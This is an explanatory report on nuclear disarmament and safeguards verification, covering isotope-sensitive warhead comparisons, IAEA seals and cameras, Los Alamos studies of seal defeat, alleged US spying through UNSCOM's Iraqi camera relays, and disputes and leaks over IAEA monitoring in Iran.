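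The signal depends on both the warhead and the foil. In a simplified case, the inspector who sees a reading of 12 can't tell whether the warhead let through 30 percent of the photons and the foil alone would have produced a reading of 40, or the warhead let through 60 percent and the foil alone would have produced 20. But if a reference warhead and another item give the same reading with the same foil, they probably match, and measuring from several angles makes a coincidence less likely. Since the readings are already scrambled, the inspector can examine the detector and all of its data, which Danagoulian's slides label "Everything open".

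The first tests were simulations. According to MIT News, the team used a model of a Soviet warhead from a 1989 experiment on the Black Sea and a pair of 21-second measurements. When the team replaced the model's weapon-grade plutonium with uranium-238, the largest difference they found was 107 times the expected random error, according to Danagoulian's slides. With fuel-grade plutonium, which contains more plutonium-240, it was 14.6 times.

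*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) then reported laboratory tests of the method on stand-ins for genuine and fake warheads. Danagoulian's group also developed a version that uses neutrons instead of X-rays. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) presented simulations of it, and a year later *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reported an experiment showing it was feasible.

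The foil does much of the trusted chip's job. A warhead with missing plutonium lets more photons through, so a host that could swap the foil between the two measurements might hide the loss with a foil that contains less plutonium. If the inspector ever learns the foil's composition, the scrambled readings begin to reveal information about the warhead. The two sides would therefore have to keep the foil under joint guard or seal during the inspection, hidden from the inspector, and the host would have to protect or destroy it afterwards. Still, a piece of metal has no software to update and cannot detect a test. The main practical drawback is that physical zero-knowledge methods often need specialised hardware and allow only limited, one-time measurements, as *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes.

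Like any template system, these comparisons also need a genuine warhead to start from. In 2011, Høibråten called this the "initialisation problem" and listed it as unsolved.

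## How do seals and cameras reveal tampering, and how well do they work?

A detector can measure a container of plutonium in minutes or hours, but the result is useful only as long as inspectors know that nobody has swapped the contents. Remeasuring everything at each visit would take far too long, so inspectors seal the container, point a camera at it, or do both. If the seal is intact and the pictures show nothing unexpected, the earlier measurement still holds. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

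In 2024, the IAEA had 1,388 facilities and other locations under safeguards. At the end of the year, about one in six (231) had agency cameras, 1,359 in total, and about one in eight (167) had equipment that could send data to the agency without an inspector present. The agency also shared 411 cameras that belonged to state or regional authorities, and it verified about 25,800 seals that year. Xinhua's figures for 2025 are similar, with slightly more cameras and slightly fewer seals.

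### Five kinds of seal

| Seal | What it records | How inspectors check it | Does it go back to Vienna? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap seal | Damage, or a swapped seal | They examine the wire on site, and staff in Vienna compare the markings inside the cap with records | Yes, every time |
| COBRA | A damaged or swapped fibre-optic loop | They compare a light pattern with the original on site | No |
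| Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) | The time of each opening and closing | They read its log | No |
| Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS) | Damage, or a swapped seal | They scan it with a reader on site | Usually not |
| Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS) | Openings and closings | They read its log | No |

The IAEA has used versions of the metal cap seal for more than 50 years, according to *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021). An inspector runs a wire around the item and fastens it inside the seal. At a later visit, the inspector looks for damage, cuts the wire and takes all the pieces to Vienna, as the IAEA's *Small device big effect* explains. Each seal can be used only once, and the IAEA at one time used about 16,000 a year. The drawback is that a good counterfeit might pass the on-site check and not be detected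 until it reaches Vienna.

Inspectors can check a COBRA seal on site. Its loop is a cable of many optical fibres, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random. When an inspector shines light into the cable, the uncut fibres produce a pattern that would be hard to copy.

Unlike these two seals, the EOSS shows when someone opened it, because it sends light through a fibre loop and logs every interruption. It suits a store that staff have to enter regularly, since inspectors can compare the log with the visits the operator has declared. It can also trigger a camera when someone opens the loop.

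The IAEA is replacing the EOSS with the AUAS and the metal cap seal with the FVPS, and it plans to replace all its metal cap seals eventually. Inspectors can attach the FVPS without tools. Its parts have unique patterns etched into them, and the IAEA says its reader shows immediately whether anyone has tampered with the seal. By mid-2025 the AUAS was in use at eight facilities in four states, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Five facilities also had a laser curtain, which detects anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors may not have to seal every container in it.

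### From the lens to Vienna

By mid-2025 the IAEA had almost finished switching to cameras based on a module called the DCM-C5. A picture goes through several steps:

1. The camera takes a picture at a set interval, or when a connected seal opens.
2. Electronics inside the camera's housing sign and encrypt the picture.
3. The camera saves it on a memory card, and a second unit in a tamper-indicating cabinet keeps a copy. Both units have batteries, so a power cut does not stop the record.
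4. The system sends the picture to the agency, or an inspector collects it at the next visit.
5. Software picks out the pictures that an inspector should look at.

The IAEA describes a camera with three layers of cryptographic protection and several layers of physical protection. Optical fibres run through the walls of the housing, so cutting into it interrupts the light. The camera then erases its cryptographic keys, so an intruder could still take pictures with it but could no longer sign them.

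The interval between pictures has to be shorter than the time needed to remove something. If moving a cask of used reactor fuel takes two hours, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes will capture the move about 12 times. It will also take nearly 13,000 pictures in three months, almost all showing an undisturbed room. The IAEA has therefore started to use deep learning, a form of AI, to help review the images, and had authorised it at seven Canadian facilities by mid-2025. This saves a lot of time, but if the software skips an important picture, the inspector may never see it.

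Remote transmission lets the IAEA notice a failing camera early and saves inspectors the work of collecting data. In Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access to some sites, the agency says its remote and unattended equipment has played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge.

### Who can read the pictures?

Encryption stops anyone without the right key from viewing a camera's images, and a digital signature lets the IAEA check that nobody has altered them. The IAEA holds the keys to the images from its own cameras. The host knows where each camera points, because the two sides agree on its position, but it can't normally read what the camera records or sends.

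Encrypting the pictures protects them from thieves and stops the host from studying exactly what the agency can see. But the host also cannot confirm that the camera sends only what the two sides agreed to. This can easily lead to suspicion, as it did over the agency's cameras at Karaj, an Iranian centrifuge workshop. Alternatively, the camera could sign its pictures without encrypting them. The host could then read everything that left the building and could not change it undetected. However, it would also learn of any blind spots.

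Some older monitoring devices used a single secret key both to sign data and to check the signature, so anyone who could check a signature could also forge one. With a public-key signature, the device signs with a private key that stays inside it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The IAEA and the host could then both check the same picture without either being able to forge it.

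### A true picture of a staged scene

A valid signature shows that a device with the right key signed the picture and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the scene was real, since the host could stage a convincing imitation in front of the lens and the camera would still sign the picture. A signature on one picture also cannot reveal that another is missing, so inspectors have to look for gaps in the sequence.

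A signature cannot reveal tampering that happened before the picture was signed. In some highly radioactive rooms, the IAEA has to use analogue cameras, whose pictures travel along a cable before any device can sign them. The agency has explored ways to detect interference with such cables. It has also studied the faint noise that each image sensor adds to its pictures, which could help show which camera took them.

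The IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems were more than 99.9 percent reliable in the year to mid-2025. It calculates this figure as one minus the ratio of failures to uses. This is a good record for equipment that runs for months without anyone nearby, but it measures only breakdowns, so a camera that worked while filming a staged scene would count as a success.

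The IAEA still treats security as an open problem. In *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), it seeks outside support for several abilities, including quickly detecting breaches of unattended systems and assessing their vulnerabilities, for example by checking the conduits that protect cables.

### Sharing a camera with the state

The European Commission carries out its own nuclear inspections under the Euratom treaty, so it often wants the same pictures as the IAEA. Sharing a camera saves money and space in the facility. The 411 shared cameras make up nearly a quarter of all the cameras the IAEA uses.

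*Containment and Surveillance* (2008) sets out the legal basis for the IAEA's equipment in EU states without nuclear weapons. The IAEA may use seals and cameras in its inspections, but it may attach a seal only if the site's detailed arrangements allow it. The European Commission can deal directly with facility operators, while the IAEA has to go through governments.

The IAEA's standard agreement with states requires it to make independent measurements and observations, so it cannot simply accept the pictures that a camera's owner chooses to pass on. Sharing is easier when the camera itself signs each picture, because the IAEA and the owner can each take a copy and check it without relying on the other. The IAEA also has to authorise equipment for joint use.

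Besides lending cameras, state and regional authorities help with system design, data security and maintenance, and they write software for reviewing the data, according to the IAEA. This help gives them more opportunities to interfere. Doctored review software could leave out the important pictures even if every signature was valid, so the IAEA would need to check the software or review some of the signed originals with its own software.

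Shared cameras are now routine, but they are only limited evidence that rivals could share equipment. Euratom's inspectors have their own reasons to catch an operator who diverts material, whereas a state sharing a camera that covers its own secret programme would want to hide it.

According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), staff at Sweden's planned repository for used reactor fuel would seal casks and unseal them after the journey almost every day for several decades. Sending an IAEA inspector each time would be too great a burden. The operators may instead have to apply, check and remove the seals themselves, so the seals must reveal tampering by the people who handle them.

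### Three seconds to two hours

People have used seals for more than 7,000 years, but users still have many misconceptions about them, according to *How to be a Better Seal User* (Johnston, 2003). Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tried to defeat seals, which means opening and resealing them, or replacing them with counterfeits, without anyone noticing.

Johnston and Garcia studied 94 seals in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco assessed 198 more in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002). Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* later reported that the team had studied 244 seals in detail, which presumably leaves out some that it had examined more briefly. The 244 ranged from simple mechanical seals to advanced electronic ones, and the most expensive cost 10,000 times as much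 as the cheapest. More than half were in use for critical purposes, and 46 (about 19 percent) had a role in nuclear safeguards.

Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that the team had defeated every seal it examined. The attacks took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes, and used simple tools and supplies that almost anyone could obtain. Expensive seals were hardly better, since each extra dollar in price added less than a second to the average defeat time.

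Argonne's attack times are alarming but can mislead, because they are for one person who has already practised the attack and leave out the work of devising it. If inspectors check a seal only every few months, an attacker could take all night, so speed matters less than whether the attack leaves evidence an inspector can find.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to the IAEA. The 46 designs may not have been the agency's, because American specialists also use "safeguards" to mean the protection of nuclear material at home. Johnston, Warner and colleagues stress in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security* that domestic and international safeguards are very different. The studies were done before the FVPS and AUAS existed, so they don't show how well those two systems work.

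Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006) states that defeating a seal is "mostly about fooling people, not beating hardware". *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (Johnston, 2006) adds that every seal can be defeated, and that makers, sellers and users greatly overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat. The best choice of seal depends on the likely adversary, the container, staff training and other factors.

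If people are the weak point, training is probably a better investment than a more expensive seal. Inspectors need to know how their particular seal can fail and to practise on tampered examples. They also need enough time on site to look closely.

### Making deception harder

An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence that someone opened it, and an intruder can try to repair or hide that evidence. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* presents four devices from Johnston's team that instead store secret information when they close and erase it when they open. To hide the opening, an intruder would have to restore a secret the seal no longer holds. IAEA cameras that erase their keys work on the same principle.

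The FVPS addresses the human weakness differently, using a reading device to compare the patterns so that the inspector does not have to judge them by eye. But that device must also be protected, and the IAEA's app for checking these seals runs on an iPhone, which is far more complicated than any seal.

When a seal is combined with a camera, an intruder has to defeat both. In the year to mid-2025, the IAEA approved such a dual system for a dry storage facility in Brazil. Suppose a seal misses an intrusion one time in five and a camera misses it one time in ten. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in 50. But an insider with access to both devices might defeat them together, so the agency wants the two to work on different principles and share no weaknesses.

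Surprise visits add uncertainty about when inspectors will arrive. Suppose a host borrows material from a sealed store for nine days to cover a shortage at another site. If inspectors come every 90 days on a fixed date, the host can return the material before they arrive. If they are equally likely to come on any of the 90 days, they have a 10 percent chance of arriving while the material is missing. This helps protect against even an intruder who can restore the seal perfectly, because inspectors may find material missing although the seal looks intact. The IAEA wants better tools for planning random inspections and choosing which items to check.

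Independent reviews can find weaknesses before a host does. Johnston and colleagues recommend that reviewers think like attackers and that organisations take insider threats more seriously. Testing only whether a seal survives heat and rough handling would miss most of the weaknesses the Los Alamos team found.

### When inspectors cannot check

A state can also break a seal openly. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* recounts that in 2005 Iran told the IAEA it would resume converting uranium and removed the agency's seals. Within days the IAEA's governing board held an emergency meeting and expressed "serious concern". In September it found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran removed more seals at its Natanz enrichment plant in January 2006, and the following month the board referred the case to the UN Security Council. Other governments could see and respond to the removal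 of the seals, even though the seals had not physically prevented anything.

More recently, the agency has been unable to inspect nuclear material in Iran. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. A year later, the IAEA (2026) reported that without information from Iran and access to the material, it could not rule out that some had been diverted. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports the agency's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent before the conflict.

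Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in June 2026 that the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing. Iran had not yet told the agency how much of its enriched uranium had survived, or where it was.

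## Has monitoring equipment been used for spying?

The strongest evidence of spying through monitoring equipment comes from Iraq. In 1991, as part of the truce after the Gulf War, the United Nations set up a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that Iraq had destroyed its banned missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. UNSCOM borrowed much of its expertise and technology from governments, including the United States.

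UNSCOM also had to make sure that Iraq did not restart its banned weapons programmes, so in 1993 it began putting cameras in Iraqi weapons plants and research centres. This remote monitoring system grew to cover more than 300 sites, according to the Washington Post report *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999). Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) gives a start date of 1995 and only 30 cameras, so the two reports may describe different parts of the system.

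At first the cameras recorded onto magnetic tape, which inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. Inspectors could then see distant sites almost live, but the system required radio equipment at many points across the country.

### Two listening operations

In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to listen to Iraqi communications. They described two separate operations:

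| | Radio scanners | Camera relays |
|---|---|---|
| Whose messages | Saddam Hussein's security forces | Iraqi army commanders and their units |
| Equipment | Commercial scanners, later an automated system | Antennas hidden in the relay stations |
| Purpose | To learn how Iraq was hiding weapons | To gather military intelligence |
| UNSCOM's leaders | Knew about it | Denied knowing about it |
| US government | Confirmed it | Neither confirmed nor denied it |

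Lippman and Gellman reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (1999, reposted by the Global Policy Forum) that inspectors carried the scanners in 1996 and 1997. The intercepted messages went by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in 1998, told The Boston Globe that the United States took over the operation in April of that year. According to the article, Richard Butler, the Australian head of UNSCOM, had approved the change. By July the Americans could listen remotely.

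The Clinton administration said it had installed listening equipment at UNSCOM's request. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Americans gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the messages relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials argued that they could hardly avoid collecting the extra material, because the same Iraqi organisations guarded both the weapons and the regime. Press reports said the extra material had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq in December 1998. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman denied that anyone had used intelligence gathered for UNSCOM in efforts to change the regime.

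### Antennas in the camera relays

The operation in the relay stations did more damage to the idea of neutral monitoring, because it apparently deceived the inspectors as well as the host. Gellman reported that the American technicians who built and maintained the stations were intelligence operatives who hid antennas inside and put some stations near important points in the Iraqi army's microwave network. Microwave links send a narrow beam from one hilltop to another, which aircraft and satellites have difficulty intercepting. A relay station on the ground, which Iraq had agreed to, could intercept it much more easily.

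The chief designer and his team made repeated "maintenance" trips to Iraq between September 1995 and June 1996. He told UNSCOM so little about his work that he clashed with its director of operations, an American colonel whom Washington eventually recalled. Gellman's sources said the CIA had informed Duelfer so that UNSCOM's staff would not interfere, but had not informed Butler or his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

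US officials told Gellman they had considered the risk of discrediting an international inspection body and accepted it, partly because they thought discovery was unlikely. Arms control specialists usually worry that the host country will reason this way, but in this case it was a government helping the inspectors.

Gellman relied on documents and anonymous government employees. He also reported that some UNSCOM technical staff had noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals from the ground when American U-2 spy planes flew over, and that an Iranian agent in Baghdad had noticed encrypted transmissions. Britain intercepted the agent's message home and asked the US National Security Agency for an explanation, but did not get one. These details make the account more convincing, but they all come from the same article. The earlier reports had also been inconsistent. An article on the website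 of FAS (1999), the Federation of American Scientists, noted that The New York Times had described one CIA spy setting up an automated device, while Time had described several military intelligence operatives planting bugs.

Ekeus did not believe the story about the relays. He said Iraqi counterintelligence agents were "dismantling these stations all the time" and would have noticed anything that did not belong. The objection is reasonable, although an extra antenna may be hard to recognise in equipment designed to receive and send radio signals. The US government's change of tone, however, supports the story. On 23 February 1999 a State Department spokesman dismissed charges of espionage inside UNSCOM as useful only to Iraqi propaganda. When Gellman asked about the relays shortly afterwards, the department would neither confirm nor deny the spying. The account is probably true, but the US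 government confirmed only the scanner operation.

An Iraqi government paper, *The US Interest-Directed Spying Activities of the Special Commission*, complained that surveillance devices arrived in well-packed cases that the authorities could not inspect. If this was true, Iraq lacked the protection that the host's veto had provided under the INF Treaty. UNSCOM needed similar protection, because it did not know what its American technicians had built into its relays.

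### What happened to the inspections

Iraq had already stopped the inspections before the revelations. It banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before the air strikes. But Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the revelations gave it evidence. Arms Control Today wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. Butler told associates that if the story about the relays was true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers". He had already announced that he would not seek another term.

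A UN panel tried to repair the damage by recommending that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, as Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The panel also stressed that monitoring should serve only to carry out Security Council resolutions. In December 1999 the Security Council created a new inspection body, UNMOVIC, with France, Russia and China abstaining, according to the Washington Institute.

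Inspectors did not return to Iraq until late 2002. Spying was one obstacle, but Iraq had also refused to discuss new monitoring until the UN lifted its sanctions. Suspicion of spying persisted. Hans Blix, the former IAEA head who now led the inspectors, said he could not rule out spies on his team but would order any to leave, according to a Reuters report cited by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

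### Four cameras at Karaj

The accusation that someone used IAEA cameras against Iran rests on much weaker evidence. In a 2015 deal with the United States and other powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement required. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring but agreed to let the cameras keep recording. The recordings would stay in Iran, and the IAEA could see them only if the deal came back into force.

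Some of these cameras watched a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. An attack hit the site on 23 June 2021. Times of Israel's *IAEA says its equipment in Iran was damaged in blast* (2021) described it as a drone strike. Iran blamed Israel, whose prime minister appeared to hint at its involvement the next day.

Iran took down the four IAEA cameras and did not show them to inspectors until 4 September, more than ten weeks after the attack. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the inspectors found one camera destroyed, another severely damaged and two apparently intact. They recovered the data storage from three cameras and sealed it without examining it. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing.

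In Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021), an Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the storage device. Grossi, the IAEA's head, found its disappearance "very strange", according to Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished*. An explosion could destroy a small storage device, but Iran had kept the camera's remains for ten weeks with no inspector present, so nobody outside the country could tell whether someone had removed the device.

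### Did someone hack the cameras?

Iranian officials gave two different accounts of the cameras' role. In October Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said the attackers had targeted the cameras to harm Iran's relations with the IAEA (Bar, 2021, *Iran blames Israel for 'terrorist' attack on Kharaj City centrifuge parts plant*). By November Iran was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras to launch the attack, and it suggested that a foreign power might have hacked them (The New Arab, 2021, *IAEA denies its cameras had role in Iran nuclear site attack*).

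The IAEA "categorically" rejected the idea. At a press conference in December, Grossi displayed a camera of the same kind and called the accusation "absurd". He said that the cameras "cannot be tampered with" (Masterson, *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*, 2022) and that they had no way to transmit data once installed (Israel Hayom, *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site*, 2021).

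The better argument is that the cameras had no transmitter, so they could not have shown the attackers anything live. This is consistent with how the IAEA used them, since inspectors had to replace the storage media by hand every three months. But Grossi's claim that nobody could tamper with the cameras was too strong, and a host that suspects a secret transmitter will not accept the camera owner's word that there isn't one.

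Iran's behaviour also weakens the accusation. In September it let inspectors service the monitoring equipment and replace the storage media everywhere except the Karaj workshop, according to another IAEA report. If Iran feared that IAEA cameras could guide an attack, the cameras at its other sites should have worried it too. Iran may have excluded Karaj because it wanted to finish its investigation there first, but none of these reports mentions evidence of hacking.

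Keeping the cameras out also benefited Iran. Masterson cites a Wall Street Journal report that the workshop reopened in August and had made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges by mid-November. Without cameras, the IAEA had no record of where the parts went.

### A camera for Iran to examine

Iran set three conditions for new cameras: it would complete a judicial and security investigation, the IAEA would condemn the sabotage, and Iran would examine the cameras before they were installed. The two sides agreed on terms on 15 December 2021, after the United States had threatened to call a special meeting of the IAEA's board. The IAEA would give Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera and technical information to analyse, with inspectors present, and would install the replacements by the end of the month (IAEA 2021).

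*AEOI spokesman* (2021), a report by Iran's state news agency IRNA, adds that Iran could not open a camera without the IAEA's agreement and that IAEA experts would answer questions from Iranian security officials. Grossi said other countries also routinely checked new cameras. The arrangement resembled the supervised examinations under New START. However, the published terms do not let Iran choose the sample camera at random, so a clean sample was limited evidence about the four cameras that would be installed in the workshop.

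The IAEA installed the new cameras in December, but their recordings stayed sealed in Iran, like those from the other cameras. The workshop had gone about six months without cameras, and the new ones could not show what had happened during that time.

Iran kept inspectors out for months without proving its accusation. The IAEA could show that hacking was unlikely but could not rule it out, and the missing storage unit left less evidence to examine. The accusation may have been a pretext, since Iran was also negotiating over sanctions and the future of the nuclear deal. Inspectors cannot easily tell a pretext from a sincere fear, and UNSCOM's history made such fears harder to dismiss.

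### From missing cameras to missing inspectors

In June 2022 Iran ordered the removal of all the monitoring equipment the 2015 deal had added, including 27 cameras, a device that measured uranium enrichment and a flow meter at a heavy water plant. Iran said in a letter that the equipment was "beyond" its safeguards commitments. This legal argument did not depend on the hacking claim. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) warned that the agency might cope with a three-to-four-week interruption, but a longer one would require much stricter checks.

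Some equipment was later reinstalled, including cameras at a workshop in Isfahan, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA: Monitoring Devices Return to Some Iranian Sites*. But months of monitoring had been missed, and the IAEA (2025) concluded that it would never be able to restore its continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges.

Inspections under the ordinary safeguards agreement continued until Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The IAEA then stopped them for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran has since prolonged the interruption by refusing to restore full access.

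In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran ended it in November. American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 interrupted the IAEA's work again. The agency has used commercial satellite images to follow events at sites it cannot visit. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes images of regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Such images cannot show whether the vehicles were carrying any of the uranium.

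In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that by November the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

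Iran says it cannot discuss resuming inspections while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear sites again. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran has also stressed the need to keep the IAEA's information confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Since the 2025 strikes, Iran has not needed to claim that cameras were hacked to argue that details of a nuclear site could help someone bomb it. The IAEA still does not know exactly where one enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the strikes began.

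## How has confidential inspection information leaked?

A state under IAEA safeguards gives the agency the design of each nuclear facility, a running account of its nuclear material and advance notice when it sends material abroad. Inspectors add their own measurements, pictures and notes. In 2024 they carried out 493 inspections in Iran alone, according to agency figures that Iran quotes in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a note the IAEA circulated. Much of this information would help someone planning to sabotage or bomb a nuclear plant.

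### What the agency promises

Iran's safeguards agreement, published in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), requires the agency to "take every precaution" to protect secrets it learns during its work. The agency may not pass information to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. It may give specific information to its Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties. It may also publish summaries about nuclear material if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. The IAEA's standard agreement has the same wording, with a blank for the state's name.

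The agreement also allows the agency to ask only for the minimum information it needs. If Iran considers a facility's design particularly sensitive, inspectors must study the documents in Iran instead of taking them to Vienna.

In 1997 the board added more detailed confidentiality rules. Governments were then negotiating the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information, and they drafted it assuming the new rules would be in force by the time they adopted it. Kazem Gharibabadi, then Iran's ambassador to the agency, recounts this in a letter reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The protocol requires the agency to have principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment that protect it, and procedures for dealing with breaches. Staff must keep what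 they learn confidential even after they leave.

Inside the agency, access depends on what a person's job requires. But the agency sends its quarterly reports on Iran, marked "For official use only", to member states, and the board can later release them to the public.

### An old server

In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than a hundred nuclear experts and urged them to call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. The IAEA confirmed that the details had come from a server it had shut down some time earlier. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, said he did not believe the thieves had obtained safeguards information. The group's name is Persian for "swallow", which is weak evidence of who was behind the theft.

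By the agency's account, the theft was minor, but a list of experts would still help anyone who wants to send them convincing fake emails or pressure them. The theft also shows why an organisation has to delete or protect old files when it retires the computer that held them.

### The inspectors' questions

In a more serious case, a host spied on its inspectors. The IAEA told member states in a confidential report of 31 May 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. The documents included questions for upcoming inspections, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025).

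A host that knows the inspectors' questions in advance can agree on a story, prepare documents to support it and clean up a site before anyone asks to visit. Vavrek and colleagues kept their fuzz-test settings secret for the same reason.

Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, told reporters on 9 June that the case dated back "a few years". A reporter asked whether the documents were Iranian ones that Israel had seized and given to the agency. Grossi said no, and mentioned documents from member states and the agency's own assessments, as reported in Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'*. If Iran obtained both, it may have learned what other governments knew about its programme and how the agency assessed it.

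Iran called the accusation slander and demanded that the agency withdraw it, complaining that the agency had offered no proof. Based on the public evidence, the objection is fair, but proving the accusation might have meant publishing more of the confidential documents or revealing how the agency learned that Iran had them.

Albright and colleagues note that the agency's report did not discuss how Iran got the documents. Knowing how would help prevent another theft, because better encryption might stop a hacker but would do little against an employee with permission to read the files, or a friendly government that had received them legitimately.

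### Twelve days away from Fordow

The agency has also admitted a mistake by its own staff. On 14 May 2025, inspectors at Fordow, an underground Iranian enrichment plant, used some pages of a questionnaire describing the plant's design. They should have left the pages in the agency's working area there, but took them to Vienna. The agency returned them on 26 May and wrote to Iran the next day that it regretted the oversight.

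The IAEA conceded that the pages partly described the plant's interior, but said that they did not compromise its security or breach confidentiality. In August, after Israel and the United States attacked Fordow and other sites, Iran replied that the two inspectors had breached the safeguards agreement and refused to accept them any longer. The agency called this unjustified.

A rule that documents must stay on site depends on people remembering to put them back, and Iran could not check what happened to the pages during the twelve days they were away. Nothing in the agency's account suggests that an outsider saw them, and the attackers had other ways to study Fordow.

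### Reports that reach the press first

The IAEA's own reports leak most often. Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026) shows that Reuters had seen the report on Iran dated 4 June 2026 by that evening, although the board did not release it until 10 June. In November 2026 AP described another confidential report on the day the agency circulated it.

The speed of these leaks suggests that officials from member states are often responsible, although agency staff could also leak a report. Leaks are hard to prevent when so many people can read a report. If ten people in each of the board's 35 governments can read it, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of passing it to a journalist, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99³⁵⁰, or about 97 percent. With two readers per government, it would be about 50 percent.

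Iran has complained about such leaks for more than twenty years. In a September 2005 letter, it protested that Western media always had the reports before the board met, and asked the agency to consider the threat of armed attack on Iran's nuclear facilities. Gharibabadi repeated the complaint in 2021 and added that the reports and the accompanying technical briefings contained far more detail than necessary.

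He also threatened legal action after Reuters reported from a confidential document that Iran planned to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges in its underground plant at Natanz. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, he blamed how much detail the agency gives its members and how it informs them. The leak exposed Iran's plans and embarrassed it, because the 2015 nuclear deal allowed only older centrifuges in that plant.

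When the board releases a report a few days later anyway, a leak mainly lets the leaker and journalists shape the first public account. Leaking a document that the board would have kept secret does more damage.

Intelligence that governments give to the agency is much more sensitive. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed a large Iraqi weapons programme that inspectors had missed, the agency began to rely more on information from outside its inspections, including intelligence. In November 2012 the Associated Press published an alleged Iranian document with calculations of a nuclear weapon's explosive yield. The AP said officials from a country critical of Iran's programme had leaked the document to strengthen their case.

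In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) concluded from conversations with people who might know that the agency had probably seen and evaluated the document before the leak. Amano refused to confirm or deny that the agency knew of it. Hibbs thought too little was known about the document for it to add to the case against Iran. Some people in Vienna speculated that Israeli or Western officials had leaked it to prevent negotiations with Iran.

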